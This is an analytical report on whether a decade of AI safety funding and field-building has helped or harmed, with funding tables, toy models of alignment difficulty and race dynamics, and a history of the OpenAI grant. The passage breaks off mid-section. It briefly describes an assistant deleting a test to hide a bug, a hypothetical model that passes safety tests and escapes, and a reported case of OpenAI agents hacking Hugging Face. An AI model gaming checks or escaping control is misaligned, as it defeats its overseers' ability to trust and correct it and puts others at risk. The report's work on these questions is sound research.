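# Has funding and building the field of AI safety done more good than harm?

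## What field-building for AI safety is and what it could cost

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems, above all from future systems more capable than the people who build them. Field-building, which funders also call capacity-building, means recruiting, training, connecting and funding people to do that work. The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its CEO, Alexander Berger, dates its start in AI safety to 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Most of the field's donors fear that a powerful AI system outside human control could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Their critics, many of whom share this fear, object that the same money and effort sped up the development of such systems.

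Much of the work resembles ordinary professional education. BlueDot Impact runs courses. Fellowships give newcomers training and contacts; MATS is for researchers, and Tarbell pays writers a stipend while they work in newsrooms. Student groups such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team recruit on campus, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, advises graduates and mid-career professionals. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also lists conferences, shared offices, podcasts for a general audience and grantmaking. The effort leans heavily towards research. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of other kinds.

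### People and money

According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. It attributes part of the growth to general excitement about language models and much of the rest to deliberate recruitment, citing a Coefficient Giving survey in which over 60% of respondents named a specific field-building project as a major influence on their path. 80,000 Hours does this kind of recruitment itself, so it has an interest in concluding that it works. The headcount is also uncertain. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 reportedly now hold full-time AI safety jobs, which would be an implausibly large share of a field of little more than a thousand. Either the two counts define the field differently or the field has grown considerably since 2025.

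The newest tally of AI safety funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder, and many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
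| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders together | 17 | 53 |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of this money is counted twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants, and Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund share donors. The Longview forecast is based on a target in hiring material that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its grants in this area by the start of November.

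Even so, funding has clearly grown. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and the grantmaker expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher because it adds up two whole funds. These sums pay for direct research as well as courses and recruitment. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying mainly because its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because they expect a wave of new donors whose money the field should be ready to absorb.

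Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Governments and companies also fund AI safety. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, runs an Alignment Project that has made 60 grants and has £27 million in funding, some of it from Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Far more may come from Anthropic's seven founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that this pledge was worth about $112 billion at the offer price. One per cent of that would roughly match Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety commitments for 2026, though nobody yet knows how much will go to AI safety, or when.

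All of this is small compared with the industry's spending. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna describes "hundreds of billions of dollars going into making AI more capable", so the whole safety field is around one per cent of the total or less.

### Four terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. For example, an assistant is misaligned if a user asks it to fix a bug and it instead deletes the test that exposes the bug.

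Capabilities research is work whose purpose is to make AI systems more able or more useful, such as training a model on more code so that it writes better software. It is defined by its purpose because the effects of safety and capabilities research overlap so much. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an imaginary world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one friendly profession, with Exxon working on "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace working on "fossil fuel safety", and everyone going to the same parties. According to the essay, AI really was like this, since two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest capabilities companies.

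Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capabilities, so that the gap between them narrows. For example, researchers might learn to detect deception in models during a year when the models barely improved. EA Forum's *Differential progress* traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology. A project that speeds up both safety and capabilities still counts if it speeds up safety more, so a donor worried about AI could knowingly fund work that also improved AI products.

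A counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant, programme or person being judged. If a fellow would have become a safety researcher a year later anyway, the fellowship gained the field one year of work rather than a whole career. 80,000 Hours reasons this way about BlueDot. If its courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Nobody measured the 10%, and the result would be about 20 careers at 2% or 300 at 30%. Likewise, a graduate who joins a capabilities team counts against the course only to the extent that the course made the move more likely.

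### How the spending could do harm

The most direct way field-building could do harm is by giving money to companies that build AI. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and in 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in total. At the time, both companies presented themselves as safety projects. Forbes India reported in November 2025 that the Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million. The couple had by then moved it into a nonprofit vehicle to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest. It is hard to know whether the companies would have raised the money elsewhere.

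Safety research can also yield dual-use techniques, which make a system both better behaved and easier to sell. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of which output is better. A model that does what its user wants is safer in one sense, and it is also a better product. *What just happened?*, an essay critical of the field's record, argues more broadly that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research "lost most of its meaning", and that a practical style of alignment work helped the three leading companies push towards human-level AI "under the banner of safety".

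Field-building can also train people who end up advancing AI capabilities. A course that teaches someone to train and probe language models teaches skills that any AI company will hire for, and the companies can pay millions of dollars to people who have them. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* collects warnings about this, including one from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, working mainly on capabilities. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but the shift can happen without bad faith. Someone may take a safety job, move to a neighbouring team and stay there.

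The effects of publicity are harder to trace. People who warn the public that AI may become powerful enough to threaten humanity are also telling investors that it may become enormously valuable. 80,000 Hours reports that some people judge the field's impact so far to be mostly negative for reasons of this kind. It also mentions a separate complaint that the field has slowed political agreement by tying AI safety to liberal politics in the United States.

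Safety work can do harm by reassuring people, even when it doesn't make a model more capable. Suppose a company hesitates to release a system because it sometimes behaves alarmingly in testing. Its safety team fixes the failures it can find, and the reassured managers release the system. If the tests could catch every serious problem, the safety work has succeeded. But if a rarer and worse failure remains, the company has released a dangerous system that it might otherwise have held back.

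Field-building can also steer people into work that does not suit them, or put off capable recruits with a poor first impression. 80,000 Hours thinks such cases are much rarer than good outcomes, but concedes that people who never joined are hard to survey. These failures waste talent but, unlike the routes above, do not necessarily speed up AI.

### How it could do good

The most obvious benefit is research that would otherwise come too late or not exist at all. This research develops methods for making AI systems pursue the right goals, detecting when they do not, and limiting the damage. Researchers inside AI companies may also change how those companies test, secure and release their models, which outsiders with the same knowledge could not do.

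Other recruits scrutinise the companies from outside. Coefficient Giving gives Redwood Research and Epoch AI as examples. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped with an independent investigation of how OpenAI agents came to hack the AI platform Hugging Face, and Epoch AI publishes data on the pace of AI progress. Governments also need people who understand AI safety. 80,000 Hours says concern about AI safety drove export controls, international meetings and the creation of public institutes in Britain and the United States, although some of this would surely have happened because of ChatGPT alone. Field-building may also help voters and journalists understand the risks before they have to make decisions about them.

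Several of these benefits come from the same activities as the harms. A newspaper interview can inform a legislator and also excite an investor. An engineer on a company's safety team can prevent a bad release and, in the same year, make the product more attractive. Weighing the good against the bad therefore requires estimating how large the effects are and what would have happened otherwise, as well as listing them.

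### Three questions that people run together

Has the spending so far done more good than harm? Answering this means comparing everything that followed from a decade of spending, including results due to luck, with what would have happened if nobody had spent the money. This is the hardest question to answer because one large effect, good or bad, such as helping to found a leading AI company, could outweigh hundreds of small grants.

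The field's overall effect doesn't settle whether each funding decision was reasonable when it was made, because a careful decision can turn out badly and a careless one can turn out well. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS. The program was then a side project of some people around a Stanford student initiative, and its first cohort had five fellows. Berger writes that funding of this kind "felt highly speculative at the time". The decision to make that grant should be judged by what the grantmakers knew, or could have found out, in 2019.

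A donor in 2026 cannot undo past events such as the founding of OpenAI, so they need to judge the effect of one more grant, which may differ from the average past grant in both benefit and harm. Berger describes many of his organisation's best grants as "deeply inframarginal", meaning that they did far more good than the least valuable grant it would still be willing to make. The record of such grants is therefore weak evidence of what an extra million dollars would achieve now. Harm per dollar has probably changed too. A few million dollars could matter a great deal to an AI company in its first years, but makes little difference to an industry that spends hundreds of billions. Someone can consistently believe that past funding did more harm than good overall and that the next dollar would do more good than harm, or the reverse.

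All three answers also depend on whether faster AI is harmful, and some people deny that it is. They expect advanced AI to cure diseases and make the world richer, so they think each year of delay postpones those gains. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds safety research, but Manifund describes most of its AI portfolio as going to beneficial uses and to accelerating capabilities. On this view, a technique that made chatbots useful was a benefit, and the world lost nothing when a trainee left for a capabilities team. The remaining harms are mainly false reassurance and wasted careers. The field may also have slowed AI down by encouraging regulation, which worried donors would not count as a harm.

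Tuna's own position is partly between the camps. She compares AI to nuclear power, saying that early accidents led American regulators to stall that industry for decades and that more thoughtful rules at the start would have left more room for innovation. If she is right, safety spending can protect progress as well as people. Others who fear catastrophe do not consider faster AI development a large harm, because they think slower development would have brought the same dangers later and with less warning. To persuade them that field-building did damage by speeding up AI, a critic would also have to show that society would have used the extra years well.

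## How the verdict changes with the difficulty of alignment

Two donors can agree about everything a training programme did, including how many people it recruited and how many weeks it sped up AI, and still disagree about whether it was worth funding. They may disagree about alignment difficulty, meaning how much work, of what kind and over how many years, people must do before anyone can build very capable AI without catastrophe. A small model helps explain why this matters so much. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are not estimates but were invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

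### When only the total amount of work matters

If a field of 1,000 safety researchers has eight years before someone builds dangerous AI, it will do 8,000 researcher-years of work. If a programme adds 100 researchers but also speeds up AI a little, through the methods its graduates publish and the companies some of them join, dangerous AI might arrive one month sooner, after 7.917 years. The larger field would then do 1,100 × 7.917, or about 8,708 researcher-years of work, which is 708 more than without the programme.

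If success depends only on the total number of researcher-years, the programme never lowers the chance of success, however hard alignment is, because 8,708 researcher-years are enough to finish any task that 8,000 would. A donor who accepts this premise can fund the programme without any view on difficulty, since at worst it makes no difference.

On this premise, the programme would do harm only if it sped up AI by much more than a month. If dangerous AI arrives d years sooner, the enlarged field does 1,100 × (8 − d) researcher-years of work. When d is about 0.727 years, or 8.7 months, that equals the 8,000 researcher-years the smaller field would have done. Multiplying the recruits' share of the enlarged field, one eleventh, by the eight years remaining gives the same answer.

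The break-even speed-up therefore shrinks as the field grows. In a field of 10,000, the same 100 recruits would make up only one person in 101, and the break-even speed-up would be about 0.95 months. The programme's one-month speed-up would then slightly reduce the total researcher-years. Training time matters less than field size. If the 100 recruits join the original field of 1,000 but contribute nothing in their first year while they train, the total is still about 8,608 researcher-years, and the break-even speed-up is 7.6 months. Recruits who end up on capabilities teams would lower the break-even speed-up further, by an amount that depends on how much harm each of them does.

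### Four levels of difficulty

The verdict can reverse if success depends on something other than the total amount of research done. Some research needs serial time, meaning years of work that adding people can't shorten. Some problems may also be too hard for anyone to solve before dangerous AI arrives.

| Level | What success requires | Without the programme | With the programme | Effect of the programme |
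|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 researcher-years | 8,000, enough | 8,708, enough | None |
| Middle | 8,500 researcher-years | 8,000, too few | 8,708, enough | Turns failure into success |
| Hard | 7.95 years of serial time, on work the recruits do not do | 8 years, enough | 7.917 years, too short | Turns success into failure |
| Infeasible in time | Stopping or slowing AI | Research fails | Research fails | Depends on whether the recruits make a stop or slowdown likelier |

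At the hard level, a small group might have to work through a chain of theoretical problems, each of which they can state properly only after solving the one before. Suppose they would finish 18 days early if they had the full eight years. Losing a month would then leave them 12 days short, and 100 extra people working on other problems could not help them.

Such bottlenecks also occur outside AI safety. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes engineers improving a robot factory through several rounds of finding, building and testing changes. Without tools for dividing up that work, adding staff cannot eliminate the time these rounds take. But some tools let a project use more effort at once, and Epoch AI, which published the article, gives teams of AI agents as an example. With such tools, a line of alignment research that would take eight years today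 might take five.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the same idea to alignment in *A note about differential technological development*. He supposes that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can, takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the shorter ones.

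Soares was answering researchers who defend work that advances capabilities by arguing that it advances alignment more. He gives an example in which they are right and the work still causes failure. He thinks studying how existing models behave can mostly be split among people working in parallel, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds mostly has to be done one step after another. If he is right, a programme that trains people to run experiments on language models adds labour of a kind that is not in short supply.

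His numbers are invented, like those in the table, and readers of the essay questioned what they represent. One accepted the argument only if success means a complete theory of alignment. This reader argued that if practical methods are enough to align AI of about human ability, people could use that AI to help align the next, more capable system. Another pointed out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide their work much more easily, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests.

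Building AGI may also involve serial work, which must be done in sequence, and divisible work, which can be split among many researchers. If the serial work determines when AGI arrives, safety researchers who speed up only the divisible work would not bring it closer. A critic who claims that a programme took a month away from alignment research therefore has to show that it sped up whatever was holding AI back.

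When alignment is infeasible in the time available, the lost month does not prevent any successful research. The programme can still matter politically. One recruit might strengthen the case for a halt by publishing convincing evidence that the available methods fail, while another might make the case look weaker by getting current models to behave well. A slowdown would also help at the hard level, where a delay of only two weeks would give the theorists in the model enough time to finish. So at the same level of difficulty, a programme could do harm if it trained engineers and good if it trained people who win such a delay.

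### Published scales of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, alignment needs little more than existing techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers against written principles. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI.

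Anthropic's optimistic scenario corresponds to the easy level and its intermediate scenarios to the middle one. At the easier end of the intermediate scenarios, researchers could make much of the progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, Anthropic considers mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the computations inside a network produce its behaviour, the most promising approach. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and "sound the alarm". It also mentions a "near-pessimistic" scenario in which the world might halt AI progress while researchers work on safety. Both belong at the level where alignment is infeasible in time and only stopping or slowing AI helps.

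These scenarios do not settle whether field-building helps, because Anthropic does not sort problems by whether more people could solve them faster. A "substantial effort" could mean thousands of engineers or a few theorists working for many years. Anthropic also has a stake in the classification. Its strategy of building leading models to study them makes the most sense in intermediate scenarios, where it expects safety research to have the most impact. If alignment mainly takes time, the same strategy is dangerous because it may speed up AI.

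Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP and impossible. P vs NP is the open question of whether every problem with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, gives rough estimates of the work these labels represent. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. The Apollo programme, counting the rocketry that led up to it, took about 3.5 million person-years, and P vs NP might take 6,000 to 60,000.

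P vs NP ranks as harder than Apollo on the scale, even though it might need less than a fiftieth of the work. It is harder because it seems to require a new way of thinking, which money and staff cannot reliably produce. The model's middle and hard levels likewise differ in what they require, not just in how much.

The essay puts the alignment work done so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years and guesses that the job is 10% to 20% complete. Both figures are rough, because AI models produced many of the underlying estimates and different models' estimates sometimes did not overlap at all. The essay also calculates that if alignment is 10% complete now, it will be about 25% complete in five years if the field keeps growing at 20% a year, or about 40% complete if growth rises to 50% a year.

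By the same arithmetic, the faster-growing field would reach 25% after about 3.6 years. If only total work mattered, field-building on that scale could make dangerous AI arrive almost 17 months sooner and still break even. But if alignment depends on a conceptual breakthrough, these percentages mean little, because most of the counted work may have contributed nothing to that breakthrough.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) expanded Olah's picture into a finer scale and treated research as dealing with one level after another. This approach suits a donor who thinks in probabilities, because solving the easier versions of the problem helps if alignment turns out to be no harder than that. It leaves open what harm the effort might do if alignment is harder.

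### Averaging over the levels

Nobody knows how difficult alignment is. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. A donor therefore has to average over the possible levels of difficulty.

The table's effects are all or nothing because each row has an exact requirement. In practice, someone who believes in the middle level would still be unsure how much work it needs. The programme changes the outcome only if the requirement falls between 8,000 and 8,708 researcher-years, and the chance of that is about 2% if every value from 5,000 to 40,000 is equally likely. At the hard level, the lost month changes the outcome only if the serial work takes between 7.917 and 8 years. The chance of that is about 3% if every length within a 33-month range that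 includes this interval is equally likely.

Suppose, then, that the programme changes the chance of success by +2 percentage points at the middle level and −3 at the hard level. Give it +0.1 at the easy level, where an extra researcher might occasionally catch a mistake, and 0 at the infeasible level, on the guess that the recruits' political effects cancel out. A donor puts 30% on easy, 40% on middle, 20% on hard and 10% on infeasible:

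0.30 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.20 × (−3) + 0.10 × 0 = +0.23 percentage points

A second donor moves ten points of belief from middle to hard:

0.30 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × (−3) + 0.10 × 0 = −0.27 percentage points

The answer reverses because the second donor moves ten percentage points of probability from the middle level, where the effect is +2, to the hard level, where it is −3. This lowers the average by ten per cent of 5, or 0.5, which is more than twice the original 0.23. A shift of 4.6 points is enough to bring the average to zero. Few people could defend a probability of 20% for the hard level against someone who says 25%, so a donor with these views should have little confidence in whether the result is positive or negative.

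Although the programme's average effect is near zero, it would do good at the middle level and harm at the hard level, each roughly ten times as large as the average. Small changes to the programme therefore matter. If it could keep the same recruits but avoid half of the speed-up, the harm at the hard level would shrink to about −1.5, and even the second donor's average would become positive, at +0.18.

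### What it is worth to know the difficulty

A donor who learned how difficult alignment is before deciding could fund the programme if alignment was easy or middling and decline if it was hard. This would raise the expected gain for the first, more hopeful donor from 0.23 to 0.83 points. The second donor would decline without the information and gain nothing, but would expect to gain 0.63 points with it. Knowing the difficulty is therefore worth about 0.6 points to either donor, more than twice what the first donor expects to gain from the programme without that knowledge.

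Real research would give a less certain answer, but it could still be valuable. A study that detected the hard level half of the time, with no false positives, would let the first donor avoid half of the expected harm at that level, which is worth 0.3 points. Convincing evidence that alignment is hard could also persuade companies and governments to slow down, which is the right response at the hard and infeasible levels.

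Anthropic lists finding out which scenario holds among its top priorities, but it says the answer might come late because the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A study of today's models might find only good behaviour whether alignment is easy or hard, so a donor would learn much less from a reassuring result than from a clear failure. The work is meant to save time, but it could use some up if researchers had to build more capable models to get their answer.

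### An easy problem that a company skips

The model assumes that once researchers have done enough work, AI companies will use it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay from January 2026, disputes this. In 1769, seven decades after Thomas Savery patented a steam pump, the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and Cugnot allegedly drove it into a wall. Engineers could learn from that kind of mistake and build a better vehicle, but the essay argues that one such mistake with an AI much more intelligent than people could kill everyone.

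In one of its stories, a company aligns a model almost powerful enough to be lethal and then builds a stronger one, on which the old methods fail. The company could fix them with some tinkering, but the new model passes the safety tests and escapes before it does. In another, a company knows how to align its system, but doing so takes time. It skips the work because it fears a competitor or because its chief executive wants power.

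A reader replied that if methods do not carry over to much more intelligent systems, alignment was harder than the steam-engine level. This seems right about the first story, which describes a harder problem with no second attempt. The reply doesn't address the second story, in which the problem is easy and the company is reckless.

How much this matters to field-building depends on how likely such recklessness is. The essay gives an off-the-cuff guess of a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI even if alignment is easy and its methods carry over. If the programme's recruits lowered that to 9%, perhaps by joining a company and insisting on the necessary delay, the effect at the easy level would be +1 rather than +0.1. That alone would raise the more pessimistic donor's average from −0.27 to zero. But a programme that intensified the race might raise the danger to 11%, which would lower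 the more hopeful donor's average from +0.23 to −0.10. Someone confident that alignment is easy therefore still has a reason to care about field-building, though more for its effect on how companies behave than for the amount of research it produces.

### When companies turn safety into performance

A company might also use every available safety method and end up just as dangerous as before, because it takes greater risks elsewhere. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this in an August 2022 working paper. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces their model with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

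In the model, each company trades safety against performance. A breakthrough lets it build an equally capable system with less risk, or a more capable system at the old level of risk, and competition pushes companies towards the second option. Seat belts have a milder version of this effect, since people who feel safer may drive less carefully, but this usually cancels only part of the benefit. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, competition between AI companies can cancel all of a breakthrough's benefit.

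The model gives much less support to the stronger claim that safety research makes catastrophe likelier. Total risk can rise above its starting point only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app with Trager, considers that combination highly unlikely in practice. A training programme can still do net harm without those conditions, because if companies cancel out its whole safety benefit, the month lost to it brings no gain in safety.

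Partial cancellation could also make the verdict negative. The more hopeful donor's average of +0.23 relies on a gain of 2 points at the middle level. If companies turned a little under three tenths of that gain into performance, the average would fall to zero, and if they turned half of it, the average would be −0.17.

The result is different for companies that already push performance so far that going further is too expensive. They won't trade the extra safety for more performance, so any improvement reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety. If a company is already fairly careful, small improvements may make it more reckless, and only very large ones are sure to help.

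All of this assumes that companies can trade safety for performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, confirms that safer designs can reduce performance and recommends measuring the reduction on realistic tasks. It adds that some designs may improve both safety and performance. Companies would adopt those designs without persuasion, but those designs are also the most likely to speed up AI.

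Companies may also take more risk because research has calmed their fears. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents methods for reading and steering what happens inside a model, says that people may worry less about models that deceive their developers, and that companies or countries might then race harder. This was speculation in answer to a set question about possible harms, and the paper did not test it.

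### Helping one company more than another

Donors who fear a race may want to strengthen the more careful companies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied when this works. In their model, developers split computing power between performance and safety. Performance equals B × (performance compute)^β. The odds of avoiding a disaster equal A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ. A and B are constants, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more capable.

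Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by about 19%. If θ is 2, they fall by about 29%, because the gain in performance creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes. More generally, cheaper computing power makes a race between identical developers less safe whenever θ is greater than α ÷ β. So a developer can become more dangerous as its resources grow, even if it never cuts the safety share of its budget.

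Jensen and colleagues then modeled giving one developer cheaper computing power than its rival. This typically made disaster less likely if the developer was much more safety-conscious than its competitor, but often made it more likely if the developer was only somewhat more safety-conscious. A very large subsidy to any one developer also reduced the risk, since that developer could get far ahead of its rivals and then spend freely on safety. A donation to a slightly more careful AI company could therefore backfire even if the donor was right that the company was more careful. These results come from a simplified model, and the researchers note that there is much less evidence on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

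*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a 2026 essay whose title uses slang for the probability of catastrophe, describes a different way for research to backfire. When research shows that AI systems need more safeguards but no regulation requires them, only careful companies adopt them, which slows those companies down. Reckless companies move ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to improve the next ones. The companies that adopt the safeguards become safer, but a more reckless company is now the most likely to build dangerous AI first.

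An example with invented numbers shows that this is at least possible. Suppose a careful company would have a 2% chance of causing catastrophe if it won the race, a reckless company would have a 10% chance, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 6%. A new safeguard halves the careful company's risk to 1%, but the delay cuts its chance of winning to 40%. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.4%. If the careful company had kept at least a 45% chance of winning, the safeguard would have reduced the overall risk.

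The argument therefore depends on how much safety work slows a company down. The essay calls this perhaps its weakest premise, and acknowledges that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety. It recommends putting more money and careers into policy and advocacy, since a safeguard required of every company would not put the careful ones at a disadvantage.

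## The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, and the 2017 grant

People who feared advanced AI helped start both DeepMind, in London in 2010, and OpenAI, in San Francisco in 2015. Some of their links to the companies are documented, but others depend on guesses about what would have happened without a particular meeting or investor.

### DeepMind's founders and their investors

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, warned people about the risk of AGI before he tried to build it. According to *What just happened?*, whose author joined DeepMind in 2018, Legg gave early talks on the risk and took part in LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed it.

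Some of DeepMind's first funding came from the same circle. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, lists seed investments by Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who became a major donor to AI safety. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis also pitched the company to Peter Thiel, whom Remmelt calls their biggest investor. They reached him through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

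It is unclear how long DeepMind would have needed to find other backers without these investors. Hassabis had already run a video-game company and made a name in neuroscience, so he had more to recommend him than an introduction at a conference. But few investors in 2010 were looking for a company that aimed at human-level AI. Losing these backers could plausibly have delayed DeepMind by a year or two, or not at all.

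Remmelt also mentions thinkers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who took positions at DeepMind, and MIRI's part in making AGI a respectable topic. The effects of this indirect support are much harder to judge. Remmelt concedes that discussing it easily becomes vague and speculative, and asks readers to start with the money.

Legg's worries did influence the company. He founded its technical AGI safety team, but also a secretive "AGI team" that some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team". Both teams had trouble recruiting because few researchers at DeepMind took AGI seriously. By 2018, according to *What just happened?*, Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg's position as a founder evidently did not give people who shared his worries control of the company.

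### The safety argument for OpenAI

DeepMind's success became a reason to start a rival lab. Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, quotes a magazine account of a conversation between Musk and Hassabis at Musk's rocket factory. Musk said that a colony on Mars would give people a refuge if AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis replied that the AI would simply follow people there. Musk later founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others, as a nonprofit to work towards safer AI.

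OpenAI planned to hire leading researchers, publish their results and spread the benefits of AI widely. Wide distribution offers some protection against a single company or government having too much power, but it does not help against a system that nobody can control. It also gives careless developers the same methods as careful ones.

There is good evidence that fear of AI motivated OpenAI's founders. The newsletter Ben's Bites summarises a New York Times history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as saying that many backers feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it. The evidence that AI safety organisations caused OpenAI's founding is weaker. Remmelt points out that Musk co-founded OpenAI after attending a 2015 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The conference may have influenced him, but he was already rich and worried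 about AI, so he might have co-founded OpenAI anyway.

One forum commenter guessed that writers and groups such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute made OpenAI's founding over 50% more likely. If they raised the chance from 40% to 60%, for example, they would be responsible for a third of that 60%. Nobody can check the guess, and it leaves out how soon someone else would have started a similar company.

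Critics also cannot blame later donors for the founding of either lab. DeepMind was five years old when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began its work on AI safety. OpenAI already existed when Open Philanthropy made its grant, so critics can blame the grant for, at most, some of what OpenAI did next.

### What the funder hoped to buy

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy, 2017). He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

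The funder thought that extra money for OpenAI was probably good in itself, but it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, which offered a chance to influence OpenAI. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit. The funder reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

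The forecast about OpenAI's importance was right, but the reasoning about harm was less thorough. The funder acknowledged that it had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly, and its sources included *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that objected to the idea. By March 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement. It did not discuss whether its money or endorsement might bring dangerous AI closer.

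The money was significant for OpenAI at that stage. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its functional expenses, which puts the total near $32 million. A $10 million payment would have covered almost a third of that. But OpenAI had wealthy backers and other sources of revenue, and the funder said it was comfortable with its share. If those backers would have provided the money otherwise, the grant gave the funder influence without speeding up OpenAI's work much.

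Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations worth approaching, though it did not say which ones. Disclosing the conflict was better than hiding it, but did not provide the independent advice that a grant of this size needed. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the explanation before it was published.

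### An objection from 2017

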